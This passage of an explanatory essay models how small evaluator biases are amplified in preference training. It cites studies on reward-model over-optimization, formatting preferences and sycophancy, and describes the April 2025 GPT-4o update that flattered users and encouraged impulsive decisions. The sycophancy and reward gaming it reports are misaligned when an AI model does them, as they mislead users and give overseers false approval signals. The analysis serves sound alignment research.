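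|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive style | 0.08 | 52% | 0.8 SD | 4 SD |
| Quality, clearly visible | 0.40 | 60% | 4 SD | 20 SD |
| Quality, barely visible | 0.02 | 50.5% | 0.2 SD | 1 SD |

A shift of 20 SD is unrealistic, because the system would run out of better answers long before that. The penalties are within the range researchers use. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) set the penalty β at 0.1 for one training method and initially at 0.01 for another, although the effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the scores.

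When evaluators see quality clearly, training shifts quality five times as far as persuasiveness, and the more persuasive style is a minor side effect of better answers. When they barely see quality, persuasiveness shifts four times as far as quality. These ratios are the same for every β, because the penalty divides both shifts by the same factor.

At β = 0.02, the average answer after training is more persuasive than all but about one in 30,000 of the original answers. Yet it would win only about 58 percent of comparisons with an average original answer on persuasiveness alone, since a shift of 4 standard deviations at 0.08 log-odds each gives log-odds of 0.32. A researcher who measured this win rate could fairly report that evaluators resist persuasion quite well. But persuasiveness accounts for 16/17, or 94 percent, of the system's total drift as measured by KL divergence, which in this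 example is half the sum of the squared shifts.

For a trait that is either present or absent, such as opening with praise for the user's question, training multiplies the odds that an answer has it by e^(w/β). The table shows the result when answers with the trait win 52 percent of otherwise equal comparisons.

| Share of answers with the trait before training | After training at β = 0.1 | After training at β = 0.02 |
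|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 69% | 98% |

These figures describe the end point of ideal training. Real training usually stops earlier and searches less thoroughly, so the figures are more useful for showing which way a small bias pushes training than for predicting the result.

### Adding a ceiling to the example

The calculation so far assumes that equal increases in persuasiveness have equal effects. Suppose instead that there is a ceiling at 2 SD, so that persuasiveness alone can never raise an answer's win rate against an average answer above 54 percent. At β = 0.02, training would then raise the average answer's persuasiveness by about 2 SD instead of 4, because further increases would not raise the reward.

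The ceiling halves the shift in persuasiveness to 2 SD, which helps. But that is still twice the shift in barely visible quality, even though the ceiling is only 4 points above an even chance. Training can therefore shape a system mainly by persuasion even when the ceiling on each judgment is low. The argument for a ceiling considers only how far persuasion can move evaluators, but the outcome of training depends on how that compares with their response to quality.

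The example also assumed that persuasiveness and quality are independent. If they have a correlation of ρ among the original answers, training that favors one also affects the other, and (without a ceiling) quality shifts by:

(0.02 + 0.08ρ) / β

If quality and persuasiveness have a correlation of 0.5 and β = 0.02, training would raise quality that evaluators can barely see by 3 SD, mostly because good answers tend to be persuasive. With a correlation of −0.5, that quality would fall by 1 SD. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, truthful advice had almost twice the persuasion rate of deceptive advice, which gives some reason to expect a positive correlation where evaluators already know something about the subject.

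### Choosing among campaign ads

Campaigns already exploit small differences in persuasiveness. Hewitt and colleagues analyzed 146 survey experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning groups tested 617 video ads during the 2018 and 2020 elections. They estimated how much the ads' effects on vote choice varied after removing chance error.

| Races | Average effect of an ad | SD of true effects |
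|---|---|---|
| Below president, 2018 | 2.3 pp | 1.5 pp |
| Below president, 2020 | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp |
| President, 2020 | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp |

A campaign with enough test viewers can detect a difference of 0.3 percentage points, even though no single viewer could notice it. If the ads' true effects follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A campaign that measured effects perfectly and ran the best of ten ads would have doubled its effect in 2018, to about 4.6 points, and raised it from 0.8 to about 1.3 points in the presidential race. Real tests have sampling error, so the gains would be smaller. In simulations that allow for this error, Hewitt and colleagues found that campaigns should spend 10 to 13 percent of their media budgets on testing.

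The campaigns did not need to know why an ad worked. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code the ads for tone, messenger, emotion and other qualities that academics or consultants think matter, but almost none of these predicted success consistently across elections. Training on evaluators' choices can likewise favor a persuasive style that nobody has identified.

The comparison is also partly reassuring, because even the best of ten presidential ads would move vote choice by little more than a point right after viewing, and probably by much less in the field. Picking the best ad helps a campaign, but the effect on each voter stays small. A developer instead uses evaluators' choices to decide which answers the system will give to everyone, and training can search through far more than ten candidates.

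### Over-optimization

A reward model learns from answers that evaluators have compared, and its scores become less reliable as training leads a system to produce answers unlike those. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized a system against a small model and tracked how the gold standard scored the same answers.

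The gold-standard score first rose and later fell, even as the small model's score continued to climb. For reinforcement learning, the curve closely followed this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model:

gain in true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The term with b makes the curve turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute this downturn mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also improved the results, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

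Some loss occurs even without this effect. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true value plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. On average, the share of any rise in the score that reflects a real improvement is then:

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

In the earlier example, quality is the true value and persuasiveness is the noise. Quality's share of the variance is 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.08²), or about 6 percent, when quality is barely visible, and 96 percent when it is clearly visible. The variances depend on the squares of the weights, so a feature with a modestly larger weight has most of the influence.

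Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Both limit how far the system drifts. Many developers collect new comparisons during training, which reduces the loss from unfamiliar answers but, according to Gao and colleagues' formula, does not reduce the loss from noise.

Gao and colleagues' experiment probably understates the problem with persuasive answers. Its gold standard was correct by definition, and they acknowledge that the experiment did not capture the errors of human evaluators, who may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. If the evaluators are biased, new comparisons will contain the same bias, and the evaluators' approval could keep rising after quality has started to fall.

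Some newer methods train the AI system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods well. In its experiments, correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

### Preferences for lists and bold text

Formatting is a convenient test of how a small bias in judgments affects training, because researchers can add or remove it without changing an answer's content. Zhang and colleagues found that in votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Users also tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's judgments showed most of the same patterns, usually more strongly.

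Zhang and colleagues then removed every example containing lists from a set of comparisons and added back a few in which the answer with a list always won. The first row of the table gives the result with none added back.

| Added comparisons favoring lists | How often the reward model preferred the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

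A very small share of the data was enough to create a strong preference. But the added examples all agreed, and nothing else in the data contradicted them, because the researchers had removed all the other lists. A 52 percent tilt in ordinary data would be much weaker. The experiment mainly shows that a tilt's influence depends much more on how consistent the relevant comparisons are than on their share of the whole dataset.

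AI systems trained with the biased reward models used more lists and bold text. The increase was largest with methods in which the system keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score. Zhang and colleagues think this is because changing the format of an answer is easier than improving its content. Training may favor persuasive style for the same reason on hard questions, where it is often easier to make an answer convincing than to make it correct.

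They also reduced the tilt by training a reward model with two outputs, one meant to capture quality and the other to absorb the effect of formatting. The preference for bold text fell from 89 to 50.5 percent and the preference for lists from 92.5 to 53 percent, with little change in accuracy on other tests. This worked because a program can count list items and bold words. Nobody has a comparable count for persuasiveness, although the number of claims in an answer might be a start.

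### Sycophancy as a learned tilt

Sycophancy differs from persuasion in that a sycophantic answer agrees with what someone already believes. The comparison is still useful because both can win approval without being right.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tilt in 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated each feature's weight using the same form of model as in the example above. A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but the evaluators also rewarded truthfulness.

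A 56 percent chance of winning corresponds to log-odds of 0.24, three times the weight of persuasiveness in the example. According to the formula, training should amplify such a preference considerably. But when Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Other features also affected the scores, and some of them worked against sycophancy.

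In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain when each outcome should occur. They prove that light optimization makes a behavior more common if the system's original answers with that behavior score higher on average than the others, which means the behavior has a positive covariance with the reward model's score. (They use β for the strength of optimization, the inverse of what β means here.) Heavy optimization depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few sycophantic answers with extreme scores can reverse the result.

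To test this, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the AI's reply. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had another system produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the rest.

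This is good evidence that the direction of a bias predicts what optimization will do. It is weaker evidence that the bias came from evaluators, because the experiment did not trace the reward models' preferences to particular human choices.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that evaluators could create the tilt by preferring answers that sound supportive or by sharing the user's mistaken belief. In the second case, evaluators' resistance to persuasion does not help, because someone with a firm but wrong view will reward the answer that confirms it and reject the correction. A system can therefore win approval without changing anyone's mind.

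### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several already used in training. This and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

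In the example, the update may have given more weight to a feature that users liked and less to features that opposed it. This could change the system's behavior even if users became no more susceptible to flattery.

OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive. Users' approval had helped train the system, so a trial that relied on their approval had the same bias and was unlikely to reveal it.

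The episode is suggestive evidence about small tilts, but it was not a controlled test, because several things changed at once. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it did not publish how large the preference for agreeable answers was or how strongly it had optimized for user ratings. The quick withdrawal is evidence that people can notice a large change in style within days, but they would have less to notice if a system had become subtly better at defending wrong answers.

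### When a tilt stays small

Researchers at Meta provide the strongest evidence against automatic amplification. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to grade how far answers in three human preference datasets agreed with users. They separated agreement with valid claims, which is appropriate, from agreement with false or doubtful ones. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three and leaves out ties.

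| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | More, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these preferences weak, which is true for single comparisons. But even the weakest is slightly larger than the 52 percent tilt in the example, so its size alone does not make it harmless. More importantly, much of the preference was for agreeing with valid claims, which a good assistant should do. The researchers point out that a reward model could still learn the simpler lesson that agreement is good.

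The direction of the preference also varied. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the preference for agreement was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to capture a range of values. Opposite preferences cancel if they come from different evaluators judging the same kind of question, but if they come from different kinds of question that the reward model can tell apart, it can learn both, and training will push in a different direction on each. The direction can also depend on how the chatbot persuades, since the reward model that Velez and colleagues tested scored open persuasion below the stealth chatbot's replies.

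The same researchers trained a small language model using an AI judge whose grading instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They chose values likely to favor sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common than when the instructions played those values down. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and decreased it in others. Actual training can therefore amplify a tilt much less than the ideal formula allows, at least over a short run with a small model.

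A strong penalty also limits amplification, but it limits gains in quality too. At β = 1, the persuasive style in the example would shift by only 0.08 SD, and clearly visible quality by only 0.4 SD. Developers use human feedback to get a large improvement, so they have reason to avoid penalties that strong.

Making quality more visible has no such drawback. If better tools, more time or expert evaluators raised the weight of quality from 0.02 to 0.40, the shift toward quality would go from a quarter of the shift toward persuasion to five times as large, even if the evaluators were no harder to persuade. Developers could also subtract a known tilt from the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. However, it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and training could reinforce sycophantic answers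 that the detector misses.

On tasks with checkable answers, developers can replace the evaluator's judgment with a program that runs tests or verifies a proof. A persuasive style then doesn't affect the reward, provided the program checks everything that matters. If it doesn't, training can favor wrong answers that pass, and developers need to fix the program. No such program exists for open-ended work such as research proposals and policy advice, where evaluators also find quality hard to judge.
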